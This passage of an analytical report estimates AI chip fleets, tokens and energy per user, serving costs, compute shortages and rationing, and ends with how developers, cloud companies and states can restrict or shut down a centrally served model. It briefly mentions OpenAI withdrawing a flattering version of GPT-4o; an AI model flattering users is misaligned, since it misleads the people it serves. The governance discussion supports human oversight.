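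An assessor can also estimate the fleet from spending, by dividing the yearly rate of spending on cloud computing at a given date by the hourly price of an H100e times the 8,760 hours in a year. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, Epoch AI's figures give $3.58 billion / ($1.95 × 8,760), or 209,000 H100e. For OpenAI, which spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, the method gives 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is within 6% of the estimate from power, but the agreement may be partly luck, since for the end of 2024 the spending method gave 506,000 H100e and the power method 384,000.

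Neither estimate is likely to include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks these could add as much as 25%. For Anthropic, Epoch AI counts the equivalent chips at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because Anthropic pays for them. A comparison of the two companies should include such chips for both or for neither.

The earlier ratio of one H100e for every 1,150 users assumes that half of this fleet served them. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the fleet gives a range of about 900 to 1,600 users per H100e. The equipment in half the fleet can draw up to 950 megawatts, or just under one watt for each of around a billion users. Actual consumption is lower, though cooling adds to it.

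The ratio has probably changed since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its fleet also triples and half still serves users, there would be one H100e for every 460 of its 1.2 billion weekly users, or two and a half times as much hardware per user as a year earlier.

### Why the two methods disagree

OpenAI's users needed about 20 trillion tokens a day in September 2025, by the earlier estimate. DeepSeek's 1,814 chips handled 776 billion tokens a day. If OpenAI had served its users as efficiently as DeepSeek, with the same ratio of input to output tokens, it would have needed 20 trillion / 776 billion × 1,814, or about 47,000 chips.

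If all 20 trillion tokens were output, the fleet would need 20 trillion / 168 billion × 1,814, or about 216,000 chips. That many chips would also process 72 trillion input tokens, since DeepSeek's chips processed 3.6 input tokens for every output token they generated.

| What the 20 trillion tokens include | Average chips | Chips at DeepSeek's peak ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | 47,000 | 57,000 |
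| Output only, with input on top | 216,000 | 265,000 |

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was then using 480,000 of its 1.1 million H100e, or 44%, for inference. The gap is a factor of 8.4 if the token count includes input, which seems more likely, or 1.8 if it doesn't. An H800 counts as one H100e, so the units match. OpenAI also had newer chips, which far outperform their H100e rating when serving large models, so the gap is even harder to explain.

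Larger models are probably the biggest reason for the gap. V3 and R1 use 37 billion parameters for each token, while Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 used 50 to 300 billion. If the number of chips grows in proportion to active parameters, a model with 120 billion would need 186,000 chips instead of 57,000. Size alone would explain the whole gap only if GPT-5 had about 310 billion active parameters, just above Epoch AI's range, and answered every message, but OpenAI also offered smaller models.

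OpenAI probably installed some of its chips before it had enough users to need them. Its total capacity grew about 4.5 times in 2025, or 13% a month. If it installed chips two months early, its fleet would have been 29% larger than its current traffic required. Including this spare capacity brings the estimate to about 240,000 chips, half of the 480,000.

Images and video could account for part of the remaining half, because they need chips but add little to a count of text tokens. Faster answers could also account for part of it, because they require smaller batches. The token estimate may also be too low, if messages were longer than assumed. Outsiders can't divide the remainder among these causes without data from OpenAI.

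OpenAI might also have used its chips less efficiently than DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's efficiency was not extraordinary. At two operations per active parameter for each token, and excluding attention, its fleet did about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP on new input and output that day, 10% of what the chips could do at peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30% for OpenAI, partly based on its own estimate for DeepSeek R1.

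The bottom-up figure is the better estimate of how many chips a text service needs, while the top-down figure is the better estimate of how many a developer has. The bottom-up figure is therefore more useful for judging whether a cut in hardware would force OpenAI to turn users away. If ordinary conversations used only a tenth of the serving fleet, OpenAI could lose many chips and still keep the chatbot running by cutting other uses of the fleet.

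### Energy per request

Developers have also published the energy that a single request uses, in watt-hours (Wh). *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) gives 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in the Gemini app in May 2025. Google divides it as follows:

| Part | Energy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
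| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and other building needs | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

A narrower method that others have used gives only 0.10 Wh for the same prompt. An assessor with a measurement for the AI chips alone should multiply it by about 1.7 to match Google's full count. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) puts AI chips at 50 to 70% of a data center's power, which implies a multiplier of 1.4 to 2.

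*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh for an average query and Microsoft Research's figure of 0.31 Wh for a median query. The paper uses these only as rough comparisons, because the companies haven't fully described the requests or how they served them.

DeepSeek's figures for one day give a similar result. If an H800 needs as much power as an H100, the fleet drew at most 2.6 megawatts, or 63 megawatt-hours over the day. That is 0.38 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, including the energy for reading the prompts. At this rate, the energy used by Google's median prompt would produce about 640 output tokens, a reasonable length for an answer.

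Long reasoning uses far more energy per query. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists a median of 0.21 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 405B, which answers directly, and 20.9 Wh for DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning first. The R1 figure is a measurement of 7.45 Wh on newer B200 chips, multiplied by 2.8 to represent H100s. The 20.9 Wh figure looks too high for a well-run service, since DeepSeek's own fleet could have generated about 55,000 tokens with that much energy. But even the unadjusted 7.45 Wh is 35 times the Llama figure.

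This makes the median a poor basis for estimating a fleet, since total energy depends on the average. If 95% of prompts used 0.24 Wh and 5% used 7.45 Wh, the median would still be 0.24 Wh, but the average would be 0.60 Wh.

The same problem appears when OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh per query is compared with its power capacity. One watt per user is about 23 Wh a day, enough for 67 average queries, but each weekly user was sending about five messages a day in September 2025. Ordinary chat therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the power capacity, close to its share of about a tenth of the chips. Again, the rest must include API traffic, longer tasks and equipment that isn't running at full power.

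### What it costs to serve users

DeepSeek's $87,072 covered 168 billion output tokens and the input that went with them, or $0.52 per million output tokens. Splitting the cost between input and output by chip time gives about $0.14 per million new input tokens and about $0.30 per million output tokens. At R1's prices, the day's traffic would have brought in $562,027, more than six times the cost. DeepSeek's actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and the company gave discounts at night. The $87,072 excludes staff and research costs.

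Prices are easier to find than costs, but they include the developer's profit or loss. DeepSeek's R1 cost customers $0.55 per million new input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens in early 2025. For the much larger V4 Pro, peak-hour prices on September 23, 2026 were $1.32 and $3.96, according to *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026). Higher prices at busy hours encourage customers to move work to quieter ones, which lowers peak demand and the number of chips the service needs.

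Newer hardware can cut the cost sharply. SemiAnalysis estimates that running R1 at 54 tokens per second per user costs $0.59 per million tokens on H100s and $0.08 on GB200s, counting input and output together. At 100 tokens per second, the figures are $2.18 and $0.11. Its calculation implies about $1.20 per hour for an H100, well below the $2 DeepSeek assumed for an H800, so these costs are closer to what an owner would pay than what a renter would.

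Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's inference cost about $4 billion from August to December 2025, when revenue was $6 billion. At the same ratio, the year's revenue of $13.07 billion implies about $8.7 billion of inference. That is $8.70 per user for the year, or 2.4 cents a day, if there are a billion users. Paying customers and heavy users account for much more than their share of the cost, so a typical free user probably costs less.

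### Serving compared with research and training

The $8.7 billion is 53% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025, in line with Epoch AI's estimate that inference took about half. OpenAI's audited accounts suggest a smaller share. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, a figure that normally includes expenses other than chips. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, including $6.05 billion for cost of revenue and $10.59 billion for research and development. Serving would then be about 35% of the payments to Microsoft, though some of that money may not have been for computing.

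Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. Running a finished model to test it or to produce training data is inference, but an accountant would probably count it as research. If only 35% of OpenAI's year-end fleet served users, there was one H100e for every 1,640 users instead of every 1,150. The plausible range for this share is 35 to 50%.

OpenAI's spending on research and development grew almost as fast as its spending on serving. In 2024, OpenAI spent $2.65 billion on cost of revenue and $7.81 billion on research and development, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. By TechSpot's figures, research and development rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, and its ratio to cost of revenue fell only from 2.9 to 2.6. The research totals include researchers' pay, so these ratios are higher than they would be for chips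 alone.

Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 also went to research and training, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing gives newer totals, but the figures journalists have reported from it aren't broken down by use. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.286 billion. For the second quarter alone, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports $5.6 billion in compute costs and $11.6 billion in revenue.

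If both articles define compute the same way, Anthropic spent 71 cents on it for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter and 48 cents in the second. Serving may have become cheaper or more profitable, or research spending may have grown more slowly than revenue. To work out how many chips serve Claude's users, an assessor would need Anthropic's own breakdown of compute spending between serving and research.

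## How to estimate how many users a fixed fleet can serve

A developer that can't get more chips quickly has to divide the ones it has among its users. To work out how many users those chips can support, an assessor runs the fleet calculation backwards:

users served = serving chips × usable seconds per chip per day / chip-seconds per user per day

A chip-second is one chip working for one second. Serving chips exclude those the developer uses for research and training, which at OpenAI were at least half the fleet in 2025. Each serving chip has 86,400 × 0.8 × 0.95 / 1.5 = 43,776 usable seconds a day, or about half the day, after the earlier example's allowances for the busiest hour, sudden bursts and breakdowns.

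The user in that example needed 10,000 new input tokens and 5,000 output tokens a day. At the rates in the SGLang test, this takes 10,000 / 6,540 + 5,000 / 2,790 = 3.3 chip-seconds. One H100 could therefore serve about 13,000 such users, and 100,000 H100s could serve 1.3 billion.

### How reasoning and agents raise the compute per user

The table shows how many users the same 100,000 H100s could serve if the model wrote long working notes or ran as an agent.

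| Type of user | New input tokens per day | Output tokens per day | Users served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1.3 billion |
| Chat, with ten times the output | 10,000 | 50,000 | 225 million |
| Meta employee, 95% of input cached | 1.1 million | 0.9 million | 8.8 million |
| Meta employee, no input cached | 22.6 million | 0.9 million | 1.2 million |

If each user needs ten times as much output, the fleet can serve about one-sixth as many users rather than one-tenth, because processing the prompts takes the same compute as before. A larger model than the one in the SGLang test would lower the number of users in every row. Even for the tested model, the numbers in the last two rows are probably too high, because the test used short prompts and chips generate text more slowly in long conversations.

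The Meta rows start from the company's average of about 23.5 million tokens per employee per day, which Epoch AI notes includes both input and output. The earlier estimate of 20,000 tokens per ChatGPT user per day probably includes both too, so one Meta employee uses about as many total tokens as 1,200 ChatGPT users.

The gap is smaller when only output tokens are counted. At 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output, a Meta employee's daily output is about 900,000 tokens. A ChatGPT user's is about 2,400 at OpenRouter's average ratio, so the employee produces as much output as nearly 400 ChatGPT users. In chip time, the employee equals about 150 of the chat users in the table if the cache supplies 95% of the input, and more than 1,100 if it supplies none. The employee uses roughly a thousand times as many total tokens as a typical user, but an assessor who applies that ratio to chip time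 could overestimate it by a factor of seven.

A small share of heavy users can take up most of a fleet's capacity. If 1% of the chat users started using AI as heavily as Meta employees do, with good caching, they would use 60% of it. The average user would then need 8.3 chip-seconds instead of 3.3, so the fleet could serve 530 million people instead of 1.3 billion.

Some people already use far more than Meta's average. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and its 90th-percentile researcher used over $7,000. If half the price is profit, as Epoch AI guesses for OpenAI's models, the median researcher costs about $300 a day to serve. That would pay for at least 12,500 average users at the 2.4 cents a day estimated earlier.

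The rise was also sudden. Willison (2026) describes a chart published by OpenAI in which the median was near zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the recent doubling time at about a month. That growth rate can't last long, but an estimate of compute per user made in the spring would have been badly wrong by the autumn.

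### How many "digital workers" OpenAI could run

Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's tokens that the company's serving chips were equivalent to 7 million "digital workers" in 2025 (90% interval 400,000 to around 300 million). This is the number of people whose daily work the chips could do, counting only tasks that AI can already perform.

The calculation divides the roughly 19 trillion tokens OpenAI could process in a day by the number of tokens equivalent to a person's working day. Epoch AI estimated the second number in two ways.

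- **Thinking speed.** People think at around 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that is 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens, which gives 80 million workers.
- **Finished tasks.** At the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's one-hour software tasks, an eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

The two methods disagree because the first assumes that a token from GPT-5 achieves as much as a token's worth of human thought. GPT-5 needed between 3 and 33 times as many tokens on METR's tasks as a person's thinking would fill, but Epoch AI points out that it needs far fewer for translation. The right ratio for an average job is unknown, so Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a very wide interval.

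The 19 trillion tokens may also be the wrong number to divide because they probably include input. An agent that rereads the same file at every step adds input tokens without doing more work. If we counted only output tokens, assuming OpenRouter's ratio of input to output, the thinking-speed method would give about 9 million workers instead of 80 million.

An older approach compares the chips' computing power with a human brain's instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and OpenAI's serving chips performed 10^25 FLOP a day, the chips matched about 100,000 brains working around the clock, or 350,000 working eight-hour days. Epoch AI says 100,000 is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 70 times as large. The brain figure is very uncertain, so this method isn't a good check on the others.

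OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday in August 2026. This figure counts the hours agents spent running, and an agent that runs for eight hours may do much more or much less work than a person does in a day.

The estimate is uncertain, but it shows how much it matters what a chip is used for. OpenAI was then using about 480,000 H100e for inference, which works out to 1,700 weekly ChatGPT users or 15 digital workers per H100e.

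### Ord's argument about the first copies of a new model

When a developer finishes training a model, the chips that trained it can start running it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2024 that those chips could run millions of copies at once. The number of copies limits how much the model can do in its first days, before the developer gets more chips.

In a February 2025 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the number of copies of a model a fleet can run depends on how the model got its abilities. Developers had mostly improved their models by training them with more compute. If they instead improve a model by letting it use 100 times as much inference on each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A fleet that would have run 2 million copies would run only 20,000, and the model's initial impact on society would be smaller.

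The extra inference also raises the price. Ord suggests that the first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do. Researchers could then study these systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they became cheap enough to have much effect.

The figure of 1% is exact only if more training would have left the compute needed for each task unchanged. More training usually raises it, because developers spend part of the extra training compute on a larger model. By Ord's rule of thumb, 100 times the inference compute is worth about 25 times the training compute. If a developer split that increase evenly between a larger model and more data, the model would be five times as large and use about five times as much compute per token. The fleet could run about 5% as many copies of the model that relies on extra inference as it could of this larger model.

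Falling costs are a bigger problem for the argument. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Those rates would offset a hundredfold increase in cost in about two years and one month at the slow end and eight months at the fast end. Fleet growth also helps. If the fleet quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, growth alone would offset the same increase in a little over three years. An assessor shouldn't multiply the two rates, because better chips contribute to both.

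This doesn't refute Ord's claim about the first day, since costs fall after a model's release. But it means the softening lasts for months or a couple of years. Prices also haven't exceeded human wages so far on the tasks that models do well. Epoch AI put the cost of a one-hour software task at $1 to $10 for GPT-5 and $50 to $100 for an engineer.

Even a small number of copies could have a large effect. One percent of 7 million digital workers is 70,000, while Epoch AI estimates that the frontier developers have around 10,000 staff combined. A developer that assigned all 70,000 to AI research might greatly change the pace of progress before the public had used the model. Ord's argument is therefore more reassuring about effects that need many users, such as job losses across an economy, than about effects that begin inside the company.

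### World supply and demand

In May 2026 Epoch AI extended its calculation for one rack to all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These 3.4 million chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. If every one of them ran Kimi K2.6, and each user got at least 35 tokens per second, their total output would depend on the length of the prompts:

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second |
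|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

People often quote these numbers as the world's supply, but the numbers cover only 40% of the world's compute. They are also too high for the chips they cover. The best measured rack produced about a quarter of what Epoch AI's corrected formula predicts, and at that rate the 20 billion would be 5 billion.

Epoch AI expected this supply to grow 3.4-fold a year and found signs that demand was growing about tenfold. If both rates continued, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple each year. Epoch AI concluded that a "compute crunch" was likely near, especially for agents with long prompts.

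Epoch AI used two main estimates of demand. One, from the newsletter Exponential View, was that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Epoch AI judged that the chips could produce this many with short or medium prompts. The 5 billion probably includes input tokens, so the spare capacity would be larger than this comparison suggests. At eight input tokens for each output token, the output would be under 600 million a second.

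The other was a thought experiment about the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, about 47% of whom used AI every day. If each daily user consumed as much as a Meta employee, the total would be about 200 million output tokens a second. Some of Apple's engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every daily user spent that much, the total would be about 4 billion a second, eight times what the chips could produce with the longest prompts.

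The comparison is weak for several reasons, most of which Epoch AI acknowledges. The supply figures assume one model with a trillion parameters, but the demand figures add up tokens from models of every size, including the small ones that summarise search results, so a tenfold rise in tokens might need far less than ten times the compute. Prices also changed during the period, and as models improve, new uses appear and small models can handle old ones.

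Counts of tokens served also depend on how much developers could supply. They understate demand because they leave out requests that users gave up on, and they can't grow faster than capacity for long. Estimates based on supply overstate how many users a fleet can serve because they assume that every chip serves users, while developers keep many for research.

Even the tenfold growth is doubtful. Epoch AI cites Google's token count as one example of it, but Google's monthly total grew less than sevenfold in the year to May 2026.

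### What has happened since May 2026

Supply has grown faster than Epoch AI expected. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6, while its peak 8-bit compute grew by a factor of 2.6. The difference comes from newer chips, which are better at inference than their peak speed suggests. Google's API is only one service, but its traffic grew no faster than supply, slightly more than quadrupling in the year to October.

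Two other growth rates are easy to confuse, and only the first can stand in for supply. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that total existing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity chip-makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

Rental prices are a more direct sign of scarcity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a chip-hour rose about 30% in the first months of the year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that rents for Nvidia's B200 rose another 48% between late August and late November. By then, an H200, which is older than the B200 and has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, rented for $6.53 an hour, whereas DeepSeek had assumed $2 an hour for its H800s in early 2025.

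Prices then began to fall. According to the index Parekh cites, the rent for a B300 fell 24% from its peak in mid-October. SpaceX, which owns some of the largest AI data centers, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12.

SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall for most contracts since its records began. According to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply rather than weak demand. An Nvidia programme is bringing more than 600 megawatts to market, SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts, and a new US export rule has forced the owners of about 300 megawatts to look for other tenants. Buyers can now reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027.

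Large clusters may still be scarce. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Elon Musk saying that prices were falling for groups of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk runs SpaceX and gains from high rents, so this is weaker evidence than the contract data. But SpaceX is also trying to rent chips for its model Grok, and will consider only GB300s that are already switched on.

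Epoch AI also predicted that tokens from large models would become more expensive. In the three months when B200 rental prices rose 48%, Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. Either each chip was producing many more tokens or Anthropic accepted a smaller margin.

The evidence suggests that there was a real shortage in 2026, worst for Anthropic and for agents, and that it had begun to ease by the end of the year. It does not show demand steadily outgrowing supply.

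### How developers ration compute

When chips run short, developers usually limit what each user gets rather than turning users away completely, and the least visible way to do this is through price. OpenAI sells a $200 monthly plan alongside its $20 one, and Ord noted that the higher price bought access to the version of its model that used the most inference. He expected this to end a period in which everyone got AI help of the same quality for about a dollar a day.

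Flat subscriptions become unsustainable when customers run agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer, Steinberger, whose 100 coding agents used $1.3 million of tokens in a month, or about $13,000 each. Even an optimised setup would cost about $3,000 per agent, 150 times the price of a $20 plan.

Developers add usage limits. Anthropic has reduced its quotas at peak hours and offered users incentives to work at other times. OpenAI removed a five-hour cap on its Work and Codex products for ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the summer of 2026, then brought it back in late August. This is according to "Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments" (2026), from The AI Downside, a blog that collected users' complaints.

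The busiest hour determines how many chips a service needs, so the period of a usage limit matters. A weekly cap lets everyone use their whole allowance on the same Monday morning, while a five-hour cap spreads the work out. If limits lowered demand in the busiest hour from 1.5 to 1.2 times the average, the same fleet could serve 25% more users.

In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, reported by Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said these limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. These figures include companies that used up their plan's allowance, which can happen even when the developer has spare chips, so they are an upper bound on the share affected by a shortage. The gap between Claude and the others does fit the other evidence about Anthropic.

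Developers also move users to smaller models, as Google did in October when it restricted free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite. This reduces the compute per user but not the number of users, so an assessor who tracks only the user count will miss the change.

Delaying or restricting a release also saves compute, but an outsider usually can't tell whether a shortage was the reason. Google limited Gemini 4 Carbon to trusted cyber defenders, which suggests concern about misuse. The chips that a restriction frees don't necessarily go to users. In August 2026, OpenAI put security restrictions on research with its Astra model, and the number of chips assigned to training experiments on that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed chips.

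A developer that still can't meet demand has to find more hardware, even if it belongs to a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, from xAI, the SpaceX company that makes Grok. The deal also included part of Colossus 2 and cost up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic had spent on all its compute in 2025. Spread over Colossus 1 alone, $15 billion a year would be $5.70 per H100e-hour. The true price was lower because the deal included chips in Colossus 2, but probably still well above the $1.95 that Epoch AI used for Anthropic at the end of 2024.

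Colossus 1 would add about a quarter to the fleet Anthropic had at the end of 2025. At the rates in the first table, 300,000 H100s could serve nearly 4 billion chat users, or between 3.5 million and 26 million people who use AI as heavily as Meta's employees do. This difference helps explain why Anthropic needed them despite having far fewer users than OpenAI.

The shortage has made Anthropic selective about its chips. In October, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A month later, 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. Both reports can be true if Anthropic expects to get newer chips, since a GB300 can do the work of a dozen or more H100s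 on a large model.

The calculation should exclude contracts for future chips. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows about $895 billion of compute commitments, according to Patience, with $70 billion due over the next 12 months, but some of this hardware may never exist. Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline. Up to $44.6 billion in commitments with another supplier, Nscale, depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find.

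### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power, owned or rented, five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column gives each median as a share of the roughly 16 million H100e then in operation.

| Developer | H100e | 90% interval | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
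| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five had about 38% of the world total, which assumes that chips start running three months after they are sold. If installation takes six months, only 12 million H100e were running and the five had about half of them. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips to rank videos and choose advertisements, and Google rents many to other firms.

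OpenAI and Anthropic are gaining share of the world's compute. Josh You puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's spending is roughly tripling each year. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that together have 20% of the world's compute quadruple it each year while the world's total triples. Their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five.

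Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects this sooner. He forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. He also expects new chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, which would let half of the new capacity provide more compute than all older capacity.

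That may be too fast. Epoch AI points out that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the available chips, their fleets can grow only as quickly as the industry makes new ones. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is more cautious and has been close so far. It predicted 18 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later counted about 20 million sold. It also predicts that the largest two or three developers will each have 15 to 20% of the world total at the end of 2027.

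Bogaart and colleagues find that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one and argues that more compute lets a country run more AI workers in its economy and, if needed, its military.

Counting chips by location can understate how many China uses, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Dean estimated that in 2024 they used about half of the compute outside the United States and China's four largest technology companies, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. The number of AI workers each country could run also depends on how much compute its models need. If Chinese models needed a third as much compute for the same task, a ninefold lead over China in chips would be a threefold lead in tasks.

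## How to limit or stop a centrally served model

A centrally served model depends on a few companies, any of which could take all or part of the service offline. Most problems involve only one group of users, one country or one version of the model, so they call for a narrower response than a full shutdown. The developer, the state and the cloud company that owns the chips differ in how narrowly and how fast they can act.

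### What the developer can do

The developer has the most precise tools because it can see individual accounts and requests.

| Action | What the developer must know | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Close accounts | Which accounts the offenders use | Some innocent customers lose access, and offenders open new accounts |
| Lower usage limits | How much each account uses | Heavy legitimate users can't finish their work |
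| Block a region | Where users connect from, or who owns a business customer | Everyone there loses access, except people who disguise their location |
| Return to an older model | That the older model doesn't have the fault | The older model's own faults come back, and software built for the new one may break |
| Shut down | That the danger justifies it | Every person and business relying on the model loses it |

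The developer can do all of this through its own software, often within hours. Finding the problem usually takes longer. After Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, it spent about ten days closing accounts as it identified them. The server fault that put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers lasted eight days. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore an older version of GPT-4o after deciding to withdraw the flattering one.

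Returning to an older model can also require more chips. If the older model uses twice as much chip time per answer, a fleet that was 80% busy at its peak would need 160% of its capacity to serve the same traffic, so it could handle only about five-eighths of that peak.

Usage limits work well against heavy use. In the earlier example where 1% of users took up 60% of a fleet, halving those users' allowance would free 30% of the chips without affecting anyone else. They do little to stop someone who needs only a few harmful answers.

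Developers can also stop rivals from distilling their models, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have been working to prevent this. The Chinese developer Z.AI delayed GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an unnamed source who blames the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime, so the safeguards seem to have slowed the company without stopping it.

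### What the cloud company can do

A cloud company can suspend a customer's account, disconnect its machines or refuse to renew its contract. It knows which machines the customer rents, so it only needs a reason that the contract or the law allows. But if it disconnects a developer's servers because of one dangerous user, everyone else on those servers loses the model too. A cloud company that sells access to the model itself, as Amazon does with Claude, can be more selective because it has its own account records.

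There is no well-known case of a cloud company cutting off the developer of a major AI model. In the closest example, from September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported seven weeks earlier that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records and had not read the customer's data. A cloud company can therefore enforce its terms without reading content, but Microsoft acted only after journalists had identified the customer and what it was storing.

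Losing one cloud provider may hardly affect a large service. Suppose a developer spreads its serving chips evenly over four providers, and the fleet is 80% busy at its peak. If one provider cuts the developer off, the other three still have 75% of the chips, which can handle 75/80, or 94%, of peak traffic and probably all traffic at quieter times.

The developer can also move chips from research to serving. If OpenAI had lost 40% of its chips at the end of 2025, it would still have had 1.04 million H100e, more than the roughly 870,000 it was using to serve users. Assuming the remaining chips were suitable, it could have kept every user by slowing its research. Cutting a developer's hardware is therefore an unreliable way to reduce a model's reach, unless the cut is very deep or comes with an order that covers the service.

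### What a state can do

A state usually acts by giving orders to the developer or the cloud company. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data-protection authority announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy that day and restored it four weeks later, after giving users more information about their data and more control over it, and adding an age check. The authority needed to know only that OpenAI was handling Italians' data and that Italian law applied. The block also cut off people in Italy who had no complaint about the service.

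The Italian authority didn't need to control any chips. Hardware controls matter more when a state has no authority over the developer or expects the developer to disobey. A state can control where chips are sold or regulate the companies that rent them out. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that export controls determine a chip's first destination but give no direct control over where it goes next. A cloud company keeps the chip and can restrict access to it based on the user's location.

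### Making cloud companies identify customers and report large workloads

The most detailed proposal for using cloud companies in this way comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They want cloud companies to do four jobs:

- **security:** protect models and data from theft
- **record keeping:** keep basic records of how much compute each customer uses
- **verification:** check who the customers are and what kind of work they are doing
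- **enforcement:** limit or cut off customers who break the rules

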